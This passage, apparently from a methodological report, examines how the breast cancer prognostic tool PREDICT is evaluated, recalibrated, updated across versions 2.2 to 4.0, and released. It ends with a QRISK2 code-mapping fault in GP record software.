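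The meaning of a change in the AUC therefore depends on whom doctors treat because of the tool and whom they treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple case with two groups of patients:

| Whom doctors treat because of the tool | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
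| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

PREDICT does not fit any of these rows. Before it was available, doctors already gave chemotherapy to some women and not others, and in the Cambridge audit it differed from the older tool in both directions. A change in PREDICT's AUC would not show whether patients were better or worse off.

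Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the imaginary cancer centre, because the model predicted that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. But a team that knew only those two numbers would probably conclude that the model was too optimistic and lower its prediction to 20. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it.

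Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model with perfect calibration before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed any group's outcomes. If the same predictions match the death rates in both periods, the death rates must not have changed. Either doctors treated patients as before, or their changes in treatment made no difference. The proof applies to models that give each patient a single prediction. PREDICT gives one for each treatment option, so when a woman decides to have chemotherapy, the relevant prediction changes along with her risk. PREDICT can therefore stay well calibrated and still improve decisions.

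### Refitting a model to treated patients

Developers can make a model worse by refitting it to outcomes that treatment has already improved. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this "naive updating". They show that doing this repeatedly may worsen the model's actual performance even if the fitting methods improve.

In an invented example, a group of women have a 16 per cent risk of dying within ten years without chemotherapy, and their doctors recommend it when the predicted risk is above 15 per cent. All the women have chemotherapy, and 12.3 per cent die. The developers then refit the model without accounting for treatment, so it predicts a 12.3 per cent risk for similar women. Their doctors advise against chemotherapy, and 16 per cent die. The next refit raises the prediction to 16 per cent, and the cycle begins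 again. With ten-year outcomes, each cycle would take more than a decade.

PREDICT uses treatment effects from trials so that the benefit of chemotherapy doesn't make a treated woman's tumour look less dangerous than it was. When fitting version 3.0, Grootes and colleagues added a set amount to each treated woman's prognostic index. For chemotherapy the amount was −0.248, which multiplies the breast cancer death rate by e^(−0.248), or 0.78.

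The baseline hazard must also be that of a woman who has had no further treatment, because the website subtracts the effects of treatment from it. According to Wolbink and colleagues, the baseline in version 3.0 instead reflected average outcomes across treated patients. In the source registry, 34 per cent of women had chemotherapy, 60 per cent had hormone therapy and 67 per cent had radiotherapy. Version 3.1 recalibrated the baseline to account for these treatments, which raised both the predicted breast cancer mortality and the predicted benefit of treatment.

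Suppose 1,000 women have a 15 per cent risk of dying within ten years if untreated, and 850 of them have chemotherapy that cuts this risk by a quarter. About 120 of the 1,000 die, or 12 per cent. A model that gives every woman a risk of 12 per cent predicts the total correctly, so comparing predicted with actual deaths would not reveal a problem. But the women who need the prediction have not yet had chemotherapy, and 12 per cent understates their untreated risk.

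To calculate her benefit, start with her chance of surviving without chemotherapy. If the hazard built up over ten years is H, that chance is e^(−H). Chemotherapy multiplies H by the hazard ratio, here 0.75, so the chance of survival becomes e^(−0.75 × H), which is the original chance raised to the power 0.75. The benefit is the difference between the two:

correct risk of 15 per cent: 0.85^0.75 − 0.85 = 0.035, or 3.5 points

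wrongly lowered risk of 12 per cent: 0.88^0.75 − 0.88 = 0.029, or 2.9 points

Under the Cambridge guideline, doctors would discuss chemotherapy with her if the benefit were 3.5 points but advise against it if the benefit were 2.9. With PREDICT's own hazard ratio of 0.78, the benefits would be 3.1 and 2.5 points, which are also on either side of the threshold.

These figures cover only deaths from breast cancer, as do the Cambridge thresholds. Chemotherapy also raises the death rate from other causes, and Grootes and colleagues used an increase of about 20 per cent. If the woman with a 15 per cent risk of breast cancer death also has a 5 per cent risk of dying of something else, her gain in overall survival is about 2.5 percentage points. If the second risk is 20 per cent, the gain disappears. An error in either baseline risk can therefore change whether chemotherapy appears worthwhile.

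The version 3 baselines may still include some effects of treatment. The registry data did not record who received trastuzumab or bisphosphonates, but the model accounts for the year of diagnosis. In ER-positive disease, the breast cancer death rate fell by almost 5 per cent with each later year. Grootes and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to wider use of these drugs. If they are right, a recent patient's baseline already includes some of the benefit, and the website counts it again when the clinician selects the drug.

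### Why untreated patients are not a clean test

Vreven and colleagues checked the predictions in Dutch women who had no adjuvant therapy, so treatment after surgery can't have changed their outcomes. Version 2.2 overestimated their ten-year survival by 4.1 percentage points and version 3.1 by 6.7. Taken at face value, this suggests that version 3.1 still sets the untreated risk too low after the correction to its baseline.

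But doctors and patients had decided who went untreated. These women were older than the cohort as a whole, yet a larger share of them survived ten years. Many probably had small tumours that did not need further treatment, while others may have been too frail for it. PREDICT does not account for other illnesses, so it would overestimate the frail women's survival. If, for one in six of the untreated women, the risk of dying from other causes was 40 percentage points higher than PREDICT's estimate, that alone would explain nearly all of the 6.7-point gap. Vreven and colleagues also suggest that patient selection may be responsible. They describe the group as having had no adjuvant therapy but also as having had no adjuvant systemic therapy, so some of the women may have had radiotherapy.

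The Dutch registry did not include causes of death, so the developers could not tell which of the tool's two death rates to raise. The choice would matter to patients. The table illustrates this for a woman with a 15 per cent risk of dying of breast cancer and a 10 per cent risk of dying of something else, if the developers lower her predicted survival by 6.7 percentage points. It assumes a hazard ratio of 0.75 for chemotherapy and ignores the harm chemotherapy itself causes.

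| Correction | Breast cancer risk | Other risk | Survival without chemotherapy | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 10% | 76.5% | 3.2 points |
| Raise the breast cancer risk | 22.4% | 10% | 69.8% | 4.6 points |
| Raise the other risk | 15% | 17.9% | 69.8% | 2.9 points |

The two corrections fit the survival data equally well, but one raises the estimated benefit of chemotherapy and the other lowers it below the Cambridge threshold.

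Results from the Dutch study of women of 70 and over support the frailty explanation. PREDICT version 3.1 overestimated five-year survival by 11.2 percentage points in women who did not have radiotherapy, but by only 3.1 points in those who did. At ten years, 38.6 per cent of the first group and 57.6 per cent of the second were alive. Radiotherapy can't account for most of that 19-point difference. Under PREDICT's assumption that it cuts the breast cancer death rate by about 16 per cent, it would save only about four women in a hundred even if their risk of dying from the disease were 30 per cent. Doctors probably gave it more often to women who were already healthier or had less dangerous tumours.

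Chemotherapy shows a similar pattern. The tool overestimated ten-year survival by 12.3 percentage points in women who did not have chemotherapy and by 1.9 points in the 228 who did, though the second figure is uncertain because the group was so small. A developer who estimated the effect of chemotherapy from these records would probably greatly overestimate it.

Continuous monitoring of untreated patients can also cause false alarms. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that these patients mostly have low predicted risks, and that which patients go untreated changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Their simulations also examine how too much trust can delay the detection of a failing model. If doctors treat every patient with a high predicted risk, there are no untreated patients left to check those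 predictions against.

### Predicting what would happen under each treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. PREDICT already does this, and it takes its treatment effects from trials, so patients' frailty can't distort them as it distorts comparisons in registry records.

This approach depends on detailed treatment records, which registries often lack. Grootes and colleagues had no details of drug regimens, so they assumed that every woman on chemotherapy had a standard anthracycline-based regimen and that hormone therapy lasted five years. If many women had stronger drugs, the model would underestimate their untreated risk, because some of the drugs' extra benefit would look like the effect of less dangerous tumours. PREDICT doesn't cover newer drugs such as CDK4/6 inhibitors. As more women take them, deaths will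 fall below the predictions even if the rest of the model is still accurate.

PREDICT takes the average effect of treatment from trials and assumes that this proportional effect is the same for different kinds of patient, which may not hold. In the ASTER 70s trial, adding chemotherapy to hormone therapy did not improve survival in women aged 70 and over whose tumours had a high genomic risk. If the true hazard ratio for some group were 0.9 instead of 0.75, chemotherapy would lower a woman's untreated risk of 15 per cent by 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.5.

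Checking the tool against registry data would not easily reveal that error. For treated women with this untreated risk, the tool would predict that 11.5 per cent would die, but 13.6 per cent would. A weaker treatment effect or an untreated risk of almost 18 per cent would explain the gap equally well. Correcting the tool for a weaker effect would lower the benefit it predicts, while correcting it for a higher untreated risk would raise it.

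### Measuring whether the tool helps patients

Even a perfectly accurate tool may not improve patients' lives, because doctors may ignore it or already make the same decisions without it. Comparing survival before and after a hospital adopts the tool is a poor way to find out whether it helps. The death rate from ER-positive breast cancer would fall by about a fifth over five years without any new tool if it kept improving at the yearly rate in the English data. A hospital that adopted a useless tool during those years could easily credit it with the improvement.

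Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the tool, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who learned something from the tool with one patient might apply it to the next.

Such a trial would be hard to run for PREDICT because the website is free and more than half of the doctors in the Ontario study already used it. The trial would also have to be very large. Suppose the tool changed 18.5 per cent of chemotherapy decisions, the share on which the two tools disagreed in the Cambridge audit, and each change raised ten-year survival by 3 percentage points. That gain is a generous assumption, since most of the changes in the audit would have spared women chemotherapy. Even so, average survival would rise by less than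 0.6 points. Detecting that rise from 80 per cent, with the same statistical standards as before, would take about 80,000 women in each arm and ten years of follow-up. A smaller trial could still measure which treatments women choose, how well they understand their options and how many suffer serious side effects.

Researchers can also use a treatment threshold as a natural experiment, without denying anyone access to the tool. This method is called regression discontinuity. Women with predicted benefits of 2.9 and 3.1 points have nearly the same prospects, so if hospitals give chemotherapy only above 3 points, any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the treatment.

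The usual form of this method assumes that the model and threshold stay the same, but PREDICT has changed several times. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the score each patient would have had under every version of a model, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. For PREDICT, researchers would run each woman's details through versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.1.

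Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations. In one, a heart disease model referred patients to a prevention programme, and the threshold changed after every 100 patients to keep referrals at about 30 per cent. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. In another simulation, it estimated that a drug lowered cholesterol by 2.0 mg/dL; the true reduction was 1.7.

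The method works best when everyone above the threshold is treated and nobody below it is. The Cambridge guideline is looser, because women with a predicted benefit between 3 and 5 points discuss chemotherapy and may decline it. Some doctors might also adjust an uncertain entry, such as Ki-67, to move a patient over the threshold, which would make the women on either side less comparable. The result would apply only to women near the threshold, and it would measure the effect of the treatment they were offered, not the effect of having the tool.

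Before starting such a study, researchers could use existing hospital records to plot the share of women who had chemotherapy at each level of predicted benefit. If that share does not jump at 3 points, the threshold does not affect who gets treated and the method won't work there.

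## Updating the model and releasing the new version

If a tool's predictions don't match patients' outcomes and treatment does not explain the difference, its developers have to decide how much of the model to change. A small correction needs little data and is easy to explain to doctors, but it can leave some errors that a larger one could remove. The larger correction needs far more data and changes the advice for more patients.

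### From a small correction to a new model

Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers that offer this guidance. They found that researchers too often build a new model when an existing one only needs adjusting. Breast cancer alone has around 60 prognostic models, most of which use the same predictors.

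The smallest correction changes the average level of risk. In a survival model such as PREDICT, the developers multiply the baseline hazard by one number. If 80 women die for every 100 deaths predicted, that number is 0.8. A woman's hazard of 0.20 would then fall to 0.16, and her risk from 18 per cent to 15 per cent. Every woman's predicted death rate falls by the same proportion, so the model ranks patients as before.

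A slightly larger correction also changes the spread of the predictions. The developers replace each woman's prognostic index (PI) with

new PI = a + b × old PI

where a sets the level and b the spread. Suppose b is 0.8, and the developers choose a so that a woman of average risk, with a ten-year hazard of 0.05, keeps the same prediction. A woman whose death rate was four times the average now has a rate about three times the average (4^0.8), and her risk falls from 18 to 14 per cent. A woman whose rate was a quarter of the average sees her risk rise from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. The tool's predictions for young Swedish women, which were too spread out, need this kind of correction.

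Neither change helps if one predictor has become more or less important than the others. The developers then have to re-estimate some or all of the coefficients. They can also add a predictor, as PREDICT's developers did with HER2 in 2012 and Ki-67 in 2014, according to Chen and colleagues. The largest change is to rebuild the model on new patients, with new curves and a new baseline.

Binuya and colleagues note that re-estimating coefficients takes a larger sample than recalibration, but they give no figure. By the approximation used earlier for monitoring, the number of deaths needed to estimate the level to within 10 per cent is

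D = (1.96 / ln 1.1)² ≈ 420

Estimating the effect of a marker carried by a share p of patients requires about 420 ÷ (p × (1 − p)) deaths. About 12 per cent of the Dutch patients had HER2-positive tumours, so estimating the effect of HER2 status would require about 4,000 deaths.

| Change | What the developers estimate | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One multiplier for the baseline hazard | About 420, to within 10% |
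| Spread | One slope | About 380, to within 0.1, for a model with an AUC of about 0.76 |
| Existing coefficients | A number or curve for each predictor | About 4,000 for the effect of HER2, to within 10% |
| New predictor | Its effect alongside the existing ones | As for an existing coefficient, but only among patients who had the test |
| Rebuild | Every coefficient, every curve and the baseline | Several thousand |

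A team can update the model with data on fewer deaths if the model's current error is large. Data on 100 deaths allow the team to estimate the overall risk of death only to within about 20 per cent, but that is still an improvement on a tool that predicts 50 per cent too many deaths.

New predictors usually come from pooled studies because adding them requires so much data. Grootes, Keeman and colleagues used records of 45,088 patients from 49 studies to add the progesterone receptor in *Incorporating progesterone receptor expression into the PREDICT breast prognostic model* (2022). The gain from another marker can be small. *Prognostication and treatment predictions for estrogen receptor* (2025) reports that adding a 70-gene test to PREDICT version 2.3 correctly classified four more patients in every 1,000 as not needing chemotherapy, at a decision threshold of 10 per cent. Each new field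 also makes the tool harder to test, because registries may not record it; the Dutch registry, for example, has no Ki-67 results.

### Letting the data choose

A team can choose among these options with a closed testing procedure, which selects the smallest change that fits the new data adequately. The team fits each option to the new data and uses likelihood ratio tests to check whether a more flexible model improves the fit by more than chance would explain. The more extra parameters the flexible model estimates, the larger the improvement has to be.

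Suppose a model has ten coefficients, so that full re-estimation changes eleven numbers, including the level. The team compares full re-estimation with each simpler option in turn and stops at the first one that it does not clearly beat:

| Full re-estimation compared with | Extra numbers | Improvement needed | Improvement found (invented) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged model | 11 | 19.7 | 46 | The model needs a change |
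| A new level | 10 | 18.3 | 24 | A new level is not enough |
| A new level and spread | 9 | 16.9 | 11 | Change the level and spread only |

If the unchanged model is accurate, the first comparison gives only a 5 per cent chance of changing it unnecessarily.

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) warns that the procedure can select full re-estimation even when the sample is small. In a registry of 200,000 women, even a trivial improvement is statistically significant, so the procedure will nearly always favour the largest change. Binuya and colleagues found versions of it for models that predict a patient's category, such as dead or alive at a fixed time, so PREDICT's developers would have to adapt it to handle the timing of deaths. They should also count how many women would cross a treatment threshold under each option, since a better fit that changes nobody's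 advice is hardly worth a new release.

### Updating on a schedule or on an alarm

Most developers do not update their models or release new versions. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, those who do usually revise a model at an arbitrary time, often when funding allows. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, went 13 years without a new version, although surgical results improved so quickly that the original soon became outdated. The developers of QRISK, the heart disease calculator, update it every year.

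PREDICT's history is closer to EuroSCORE's. The developers refitted it in 2017 with longer follow-up, but on the same women, who were diagnosed from 1999 to 2003. *The Development of the Prognostic Breast Cancer Model PREDICT* describes doctoral research that was part of the later work on replacing those data.

A scheduled check could have revealed the problem sooner. ER-positive death rates were falling by almost 5 per cent a year, so women diagnosed in 2005, four years after the middle of the original period, would have had a death rate about 17 per cent below the prediction. Their ten-year outcomes were complete in 2015, two years before the refit. However, English records from those years often lacked the tumour's ER status, so the check would have depended on the regions with better data.

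Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, compare two ways of organising model updates. In proactive updating, the team tries out new versions whenever new data arrive, even if the current model is performing well. In reactive updating, the team tests the current model first and changes it only if its performance has fallen below a preset limit or there is another reason to act, such as a new predictor.

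### Ten years of updates to a cystic fibrosis model

Tanner and colleagues tried both methods on a model that predicts five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that shortens life. Treatment has improved quickly, and the median predicted survival age in the UK rose by more than ten years in a decade, to 56. The researchers used registry records of 9,933 people, of whom 2,058 died or had a transplant. They fitted the first model to patients reviewed in 2005 and followed to 2010, then simulated the next ten years by adding one year's data at a time.

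Each year the researchers fitted any updates to a random three quarters of the new data and tested them on the remaining quarter. Under the proactive method, they considered either keeping the current model or using one of four Bayesian updates, which combine the old estimates with the new data and differ in how much weight they give the old estimates. An update was acceptable only if it was clearly better than the current model on at least one of four measures and not worse by more than a set margin on any of them. The measures were the calibration intercept and slope, a ranking score similar to the AUC, and the Brier score, which measures overall prediction error. If several updates passed, the researchers chose the one with the best calibration intercept.

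Under the reactive method, they updated the model if any of the following happened:

- The ranking score fell by 2 per cent or more.
- The Brier score rose by 0.01 or more.
- The calibration intercept was more than 0.1 from 0, or the slope more than 0.1 from 1.
- A new predictor became available.

The proactive method changed the model in nine of the ten years, and the reactive method in six. In most years, both gave better predictions than leaving the model alone. By the tenth year of the reactive test, about 77 people died or had a transplant for every 100 the original model predicted, compared with 91 for every 100 the updated model predicted.

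More frequent updating did not improve calibration. From the fourth to the seventh year, the reactive method left the model unchanged, and that model was slightly better calibrated than the one updated every year. Stricter limits, which triggered more updates, also made calibration worse. When new predictors forced a refit in the eighth year, the number of events went from 3 per cent to 16 per cent above the prediction.

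Tanner and colleagues also report that the final proactive model's ranking score was 0.08 higher than the first model's, but this compares 0.92 in the last year's patients with 0.84 in the first year's. The original model scored 0.91 in the last year's patients, so updating accounts for only about 0.01 of the gain.

PREDICT's operators could check performance every year but change the model only when an error is large enough to affect advice. They would need to set the threshold for a change according to the number of deaths. With 100 deaths, even a perfectly accurate model would have a calibration intercept more than 0.1 from zero about a third of the time. With 400 deaths, this would happen about one time in twenty. A new drug can justify an update before any outcomes are available, and the developers can take its effect from trials, as they do for chemotherapy.

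### Rejecting updates that only seem better

Developers often try several updates and keep the one with the best score, which makes that update look better than it is. Suppose ten updates are all exactly as good as the current model, and chance typically moves each measured score by half a point. On average, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.8 points better than the current model.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often updates that had looked better turned out to be no better, or worse, on data set aside to check them. The share was between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent in five collections of datasets. It was 38 to 64 per cent among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, and at most 4 per cent among those with an apparent gain of more than two points.

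BRIDGE is a test that an update must pass before it replaces the current model. The developers divide their data into three parts, choose the best update using two of them and measure its gain on the third. They repeat this until each part has been used once for testing. They then resample the results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance, and accept the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain, the 5th percentile of the resampled values, exceeds a minimum set in advance.

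In a replay of 12 clinical prediction tasks, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 20 per cent to zero under a strict test. The tasks came from only six sources, and when Sunaryono treated the source as the unit of analysis, the reduction was no longer statistically clear. A strict test will also reject some small but real improvements. For a tool like PREDICT, this is often acceptable because every release makes thousands of doctors adjust to new numbers.

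A series of individually acceptable updates can make a model worse. If the rules allow each version to be slightly worse than the last on some measure, ten small losses may add up to a large one. Sunaryono cites earlier work that calls this "bio-creep". Developers can guard against it by comparing each proposed version with an older reference version as well as the current one.

Sunaryono describes another test, which requires an update to perform at least as well as the current model in each subgroup and keeps the current model for any subgroup where the update does worse. Among Dutch patients, this rule would probably have stopped version 3.1 from replacing version 2.2 for women over 75, for whom the older version was more accurate.

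### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

For version 3.0, Grootes and colleagues replaced the old data with records of English patients diagnosed between 2000 and 2017. The national registry held 372,110 eligible cases, but only 44 per cent had complete data. The eastern region and the West Midlands had the most complete records, so the developers built the model on 35,474 women from the east and tested it on the West Midlands and the other regions.

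The developers used the larger sample to correct the effect of age as well as the average risk. Version 2 had relied on fewer than 1,000 women with ER-negative tumours and assumed that their risk changed steadily with age. With data on 4,644 such women, the developers found that both the youngest and the oldest had a worse outlook.

The table compares predicted with observed breast cancer deaths at ten years. The "rescaled" column, calculated from the published totals, shows roughly what would have happened if the developers had only multiplied version 2.2's predictions by a number that made them correct in the eastern region.

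| Registry and tumour type | Observed deaths | Version 2.2 | Version 2.2 rescaled | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern, ER-negative | 1,123 | 19% too many | exact by design | 3% too few |
| Eastern, ER-positive | 2,385 | 23% too many | exact by design | 2% too few |
| West Midlands, ER-negative | 810 | 26% too many | 6% too many | about right |
| West Midlands, ER-positive | 1,509 | 35% too many | 10% too many | 6% too many |
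| Others, ER-negative | 1,789 | 42% too many | 19% too many | 4% too few |
| Others, ER-positive | 2,865 | 56% too many | 27% too many | 3% too many |

The simple correction would have worked fairly well in the West Midlands but not in the other regions. In those regions, complete records came mostly from later years, when survival was better, so a single multiplier based on the eastern patients was too high. Ranking improved only a little, with the ten-year AUC in the West Midlands rising from 0.782 to 0.795.

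Version 3.0 was less accurate at predicting deaths from other causes. At ten years it predicted 9 per cent too few in one of the two test datasets and 13 per cent too few in the other. The developers had this result before release, and the same kind of error later appeared in predictions for older Dutch women.

**The year of diagnosis.** A model fitted to 18 years of patients without regard to date describes someone from about the middle of that period. To avoid this, the developers included the year of diagnosis as a predictor. For ER-positive disease, they multiply the breast cancer death rate by

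e^(−0.048 × (year − 2000))

The multiplier for a woman diagnosed in 2017 is 0.44, so her death rate is less than half that of a similar woman diagnosed in 2000. The death rate fell nearly as steeply for ER-negative disease, at 0.046 a year, but more slowly for other causes of death, at 0.021 a year.

The ten-year figure for recent patients still relies heavily on extrapolation. Follow-up ended in December 2018, so only women diagnosed by the end of 2008 could have ten years of follow-up, and those diagnosed in 2017 could have no more than two. The model assumes that the yearly improvement applies equally to early and late deaths. If new treatments only postpone some deaths from the third year to the eighth, the ten-year figure will be too optimistic.

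Grootes and colleagues do not say which year the tool should use for a woman diagnosed after 2017. The choice could affect her treatment. Suppose a woman diagnosed in 2017 has an untreated ten-year risk of 15 per cent. If the improvement continued at the same rate, a similar woman diagnosed in 2026 would have a risk of 10 per cent. With the same assumed effect of chemotherapy as before, the predicted benefit would fall from 3.5 to 2.4 percentage points, which is below the Cambridge threshold for discussing treatment. The developers should state which year they use and why.

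Temporal recalibration is an alternative to projecting a trend. Developers estimate the coefficients from all their patients, then set the baseline using only deaths in a recent period. The baseline then reflects recent death rates, but developers have to repeat the step regularly to keep it current.

Grootes and colleagues compared the two versions in 32,408 West Midlands women to see who changed risk category. They used three risk bands matched to the Cambridge guideline, with low risk defined as under 15 per cent and high risk as over 20 per cent.

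| Rated by version 2.2 | Low in version 3.0 | Medium in version 3.0 | High in version 3.0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22,132 | 216 | 7 | 22,355 |
| Medium | 2,902 | 791 | 159 | 3,852 |
| High | 919 | 1,533 | 3,749 | 6,201 |

The paper reports that 4,203 women (13 per cent) changed category, but its table gives 5,736 (18 per cent). The difference equals the 1,533 women who moved from high to medium risk, so the stated total apparently leaves them out. This omission matters because, under the Cambridge guideline, these women's doctors would go from recommending chemotherapy to discussing it. The paper also prints 157 where its row and column totals require 159.

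Of the 10,053 women whom version 2.2 rated medium or high risk, the new model rated 3,821 (38 per cent) low risk. Anglia Ruskin University said at the launch that the model should reduce the need for chemotherapy in "up to 38%" of patients who would previously have been advised to consider it. The real reduction is probably smaller. Three quarters of the 3,821 came from the medium group. Doctors would only have discussed chemotherapy with these women, and some would have declined it. The figure also predates version 3.1, whose corrected baseline raised predicted breast cancer deaths and would have moved some of the 3,821 back to a higher category.

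The developers would need to report what happened to the reclassified women, because counting them does not show which version is right. Binuya and colleagues recommend measuring net benefit, which weighs the patients whom treatment might help against those treated unnecessarily. At a threshold of 15 per cent, each unnecessary treatment counts as 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.18, of a correctly selected woman. If 100 of every 1,000 reclassified women would die without chemotherapy, treating them all scores 100 − 900 × 0.18, or about −60, and version 3.0 correctly classifies them as low risk. If 200 would die, the score is about +60, and version 2.2's classification is correct. The calculation requires the women's risk without chemotherapy, so the developers would have to adjust for the chemotherapy that many of them received.

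The developers divided patients in the West Midlands into fifths by risk, and version 3.0 was accurate in every fifth, which suggests that most of the moves were justified. They could have tested this directly with the records they already had.

### Version 4.0

The developers have already refitted the model again, and *PREDICT breast v4.0* describes the new version, which is based on 172,208 cases from across the UK. They randomly assigned half the cases to building the model and half to testing it. Predicted breast cancer deaths were within 5 per cent of the observed number, and the AUC was 0.735 for ER-negative and 0.794 for ER-positive disease. Calibration and ranking were only slightly better than in version 3.1.

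Version 4.0's small advantage over version 3.1 may be partly due to the study design. The data used to build and test version 4.0 came from the same registries and years, so it was tested on patients very similar to those it was built on, whereas version 3.1 was built on patients from a single region. A test on patients from another country would be more informative.

The developers described version 4.0 in a journal in 2025, but in August 2026 Wolbink and colleagues wrote that neither it nor the later version 4.1.1 was publicly available, and that neither accounts for other illnesses. The delay in release does little harm if the improvement is as small as the developers report. A new release would give doctors a third set of predictions while some guidelines still recommend the first.

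### Two versions online at once

The developers put version 3.0 at a new web address and left the old site, Predict, running. A notice on the old site mentions more recent data "which shows people survive longer". It does not say that the old version predicted too many deaths in England, or when the old site will close. The text of the old site's printout has no version number, so a doctor who finds a printout in a patient's file may not know which model produced it.

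The new address does not identify the version either, because Hashiguchi and colleagues give it for version 3.0 and Wolbink and colleagues give it for version 3.1. A woman who used it before and after the correction could have received two different answers from what looked like the same tool.

The copy of PREDICT on Evidencio, a calculator platform, adds to the confusion about which version is in use. It is labelled "Version: 1.7", which appears to be the platform's own numbering and does not match any PREDICT release described in the research papers.

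One patient wrote on a cancer charity's forum that the new version put the benefit of chemotherapy below 3 per cent, while the old one put it just above 5. The patient's oncologist was using the old version, saying the new one had not yet been validated or adopted in Britain. Under the Cambridge thresholds, chemotherapy would be recommended on the old version's result but not on the new one's.

Both websites could have been working correctly and still produced this gap. If the old version gave an untreated risk of 23 per cent, the benefit would be 5.2 percentage points under the usual assumed treatment effect. If the new version used half the death rate, the benefit would be 2.9 points. At the yearly rate of improvement in the English data, the death rate for ER-positive disease halves in about 14 years, which is roughly the time separating the two versions' patients. In the West Midlands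 comparison, about one in seven women rated high risk by version 2.2 moved straight to low risk. The patient's newer figure may also have been too low, because it seems to have come from version 3.0, before the baseline was corrected.

News of the release also spread informally. On an Australian patient forum, byo_boy shared the new address in *New version of the Predict tool* and reported that the new version gave "a somewhat more positive outlook".

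Dutch guidelines still named version 2.2 more than a year and a half after the new version's launch. Until Vreven and colleagues published their comparison, no version after 2.0 had been tested on the general Dutch population, so there was little local evidence for a change. There was also less reason to hurry than in England, because version 2.2 predicted only about 7 per cent too many deaths from all causes in the Dutch cohort.

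Published research also lags behind new releases. The Japanese and Swedish teams published their comparisons in early 2026, but they tested version 3.0, which version 3.1 had replaced in 2024. A guideline committee that relies on published tests will therefore often read about a model that is no longer online.

An old version may need to stay available for a while, because doctors who must follow a guideline need the version it names and researchers need it for comparison. But a patient who finds both versions online cannot tell which to believe, and a doctor who prefers to give or avoid chemotherapy can pick the version that supports that preference.

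### A release checklist

The problems with the move to version 3 suggest what developers should do before and after a release, besides obtaining any regulatory approval the change requires.

1. **Compare the versions in subgroups.** Run both on the same patients, divided at least by age, ER status, HER2 status and stage, and publish the results before the launch. Include deaths from other causes. If the new version is worse for a group, correct it or show a warning with the size and direction of the error on the results page.

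2. **Report who crosses a threshold.** Give the number of women who move in each direction and check that the cells add up to the stated total. Compare predicted with observed deaths among those who moved. If developers correct the model after the comparison, as they did with version 3.1, they should repeat it and withdraw any publicised figure that no longer holds.

3. **Give guideline bodies notice.** Six months before the launch, send them the comparison and a summary of what will change. Offer the code to national registries at the same time, so that researchers can test the version that patients will actually use. The Dutch comparison needed only existing records and the developers' code, and could have been ready at launch.

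4. **Explain changes to the form.** Version 2.2 asked which "generation" of chemotherapy a woman would receive, whereas version 3.1 asks whether it is a standard-dose anthracycline regimen or a stronger one. A doctor used to the old form could choose the wrong option.

5. **Put the full version number on every result.** It should appear on the screen, on the printout and in every licensed copy, with the date of the calculation and the year of diagnosis that the model assumed. "Version 3" is not enough, because versions 3.0 and 3.1 give different answers.

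6. **Tell doctors what to do about patients who are still deciding.** A woman who received a prediction last week may not have started treatment. Her doctor should recalculate it, show her both results and explain that the new one is based on more recent patients. If chemotherapy has begun, a lower predicted benefit is a reason for a conversation, not for stopping automatically.

7. **Set a retirement date for the old version.** Announce it at the launch and show it on the old site. A year would give most guideline bodies time to respond. After that, the old address should lead to the new tool, and the old model should remain available only as code for researchers. Licensees should have to meet the same date.

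The developers should make an exception to the retirement date if the old version is clearly more accurate for some patients, as version 2.2 was for Dutch women over 75. Closing it would leave those patients' doctors with worse predictions, so it should stay open for that group, with a notice stating whom it is for, until the developers have corrected the new version.

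## Handling faults and keeping the service running

A prognostic tool can also give wrong answers because its software does not calculate what the developers intended. Monitoring with registry data will usually miss such a fault, because researchers run their own copy of the formula on past patients and may find that copy accurate while a faulty one in a clinic gives wrong predictions. GPs in England used one such faulty copy for seven years.

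### Why a sound formula gave wrong scores

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs use the result to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. ClinRisk developed the software, and other companies built it into GPs' record systems. Nearly all suppliers of these systems had adopted it by 2010, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 goes open source* (2010). One supplier was The Phoenix Partnership (TPP), whose SystmOne record system was in about 2,600 practices by 2016.

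GP records store each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used the Read 2 code set and SystmOne used CTV3, so each code in one set had to be matched to its equivalent in the other. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were already missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that errors in the matching (code mapping) made the problem worse.

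TPP and the regulator did not name the codes in their public statements. Atrial fibrillation, for example, is an irregular heartbeat that greatly raises the risk of a stroke. If its code has no match, the calculator treats the patient as not having it, and the score is too low. The score is too high if the code for a harmless condition is matched to atrial fibrillation.

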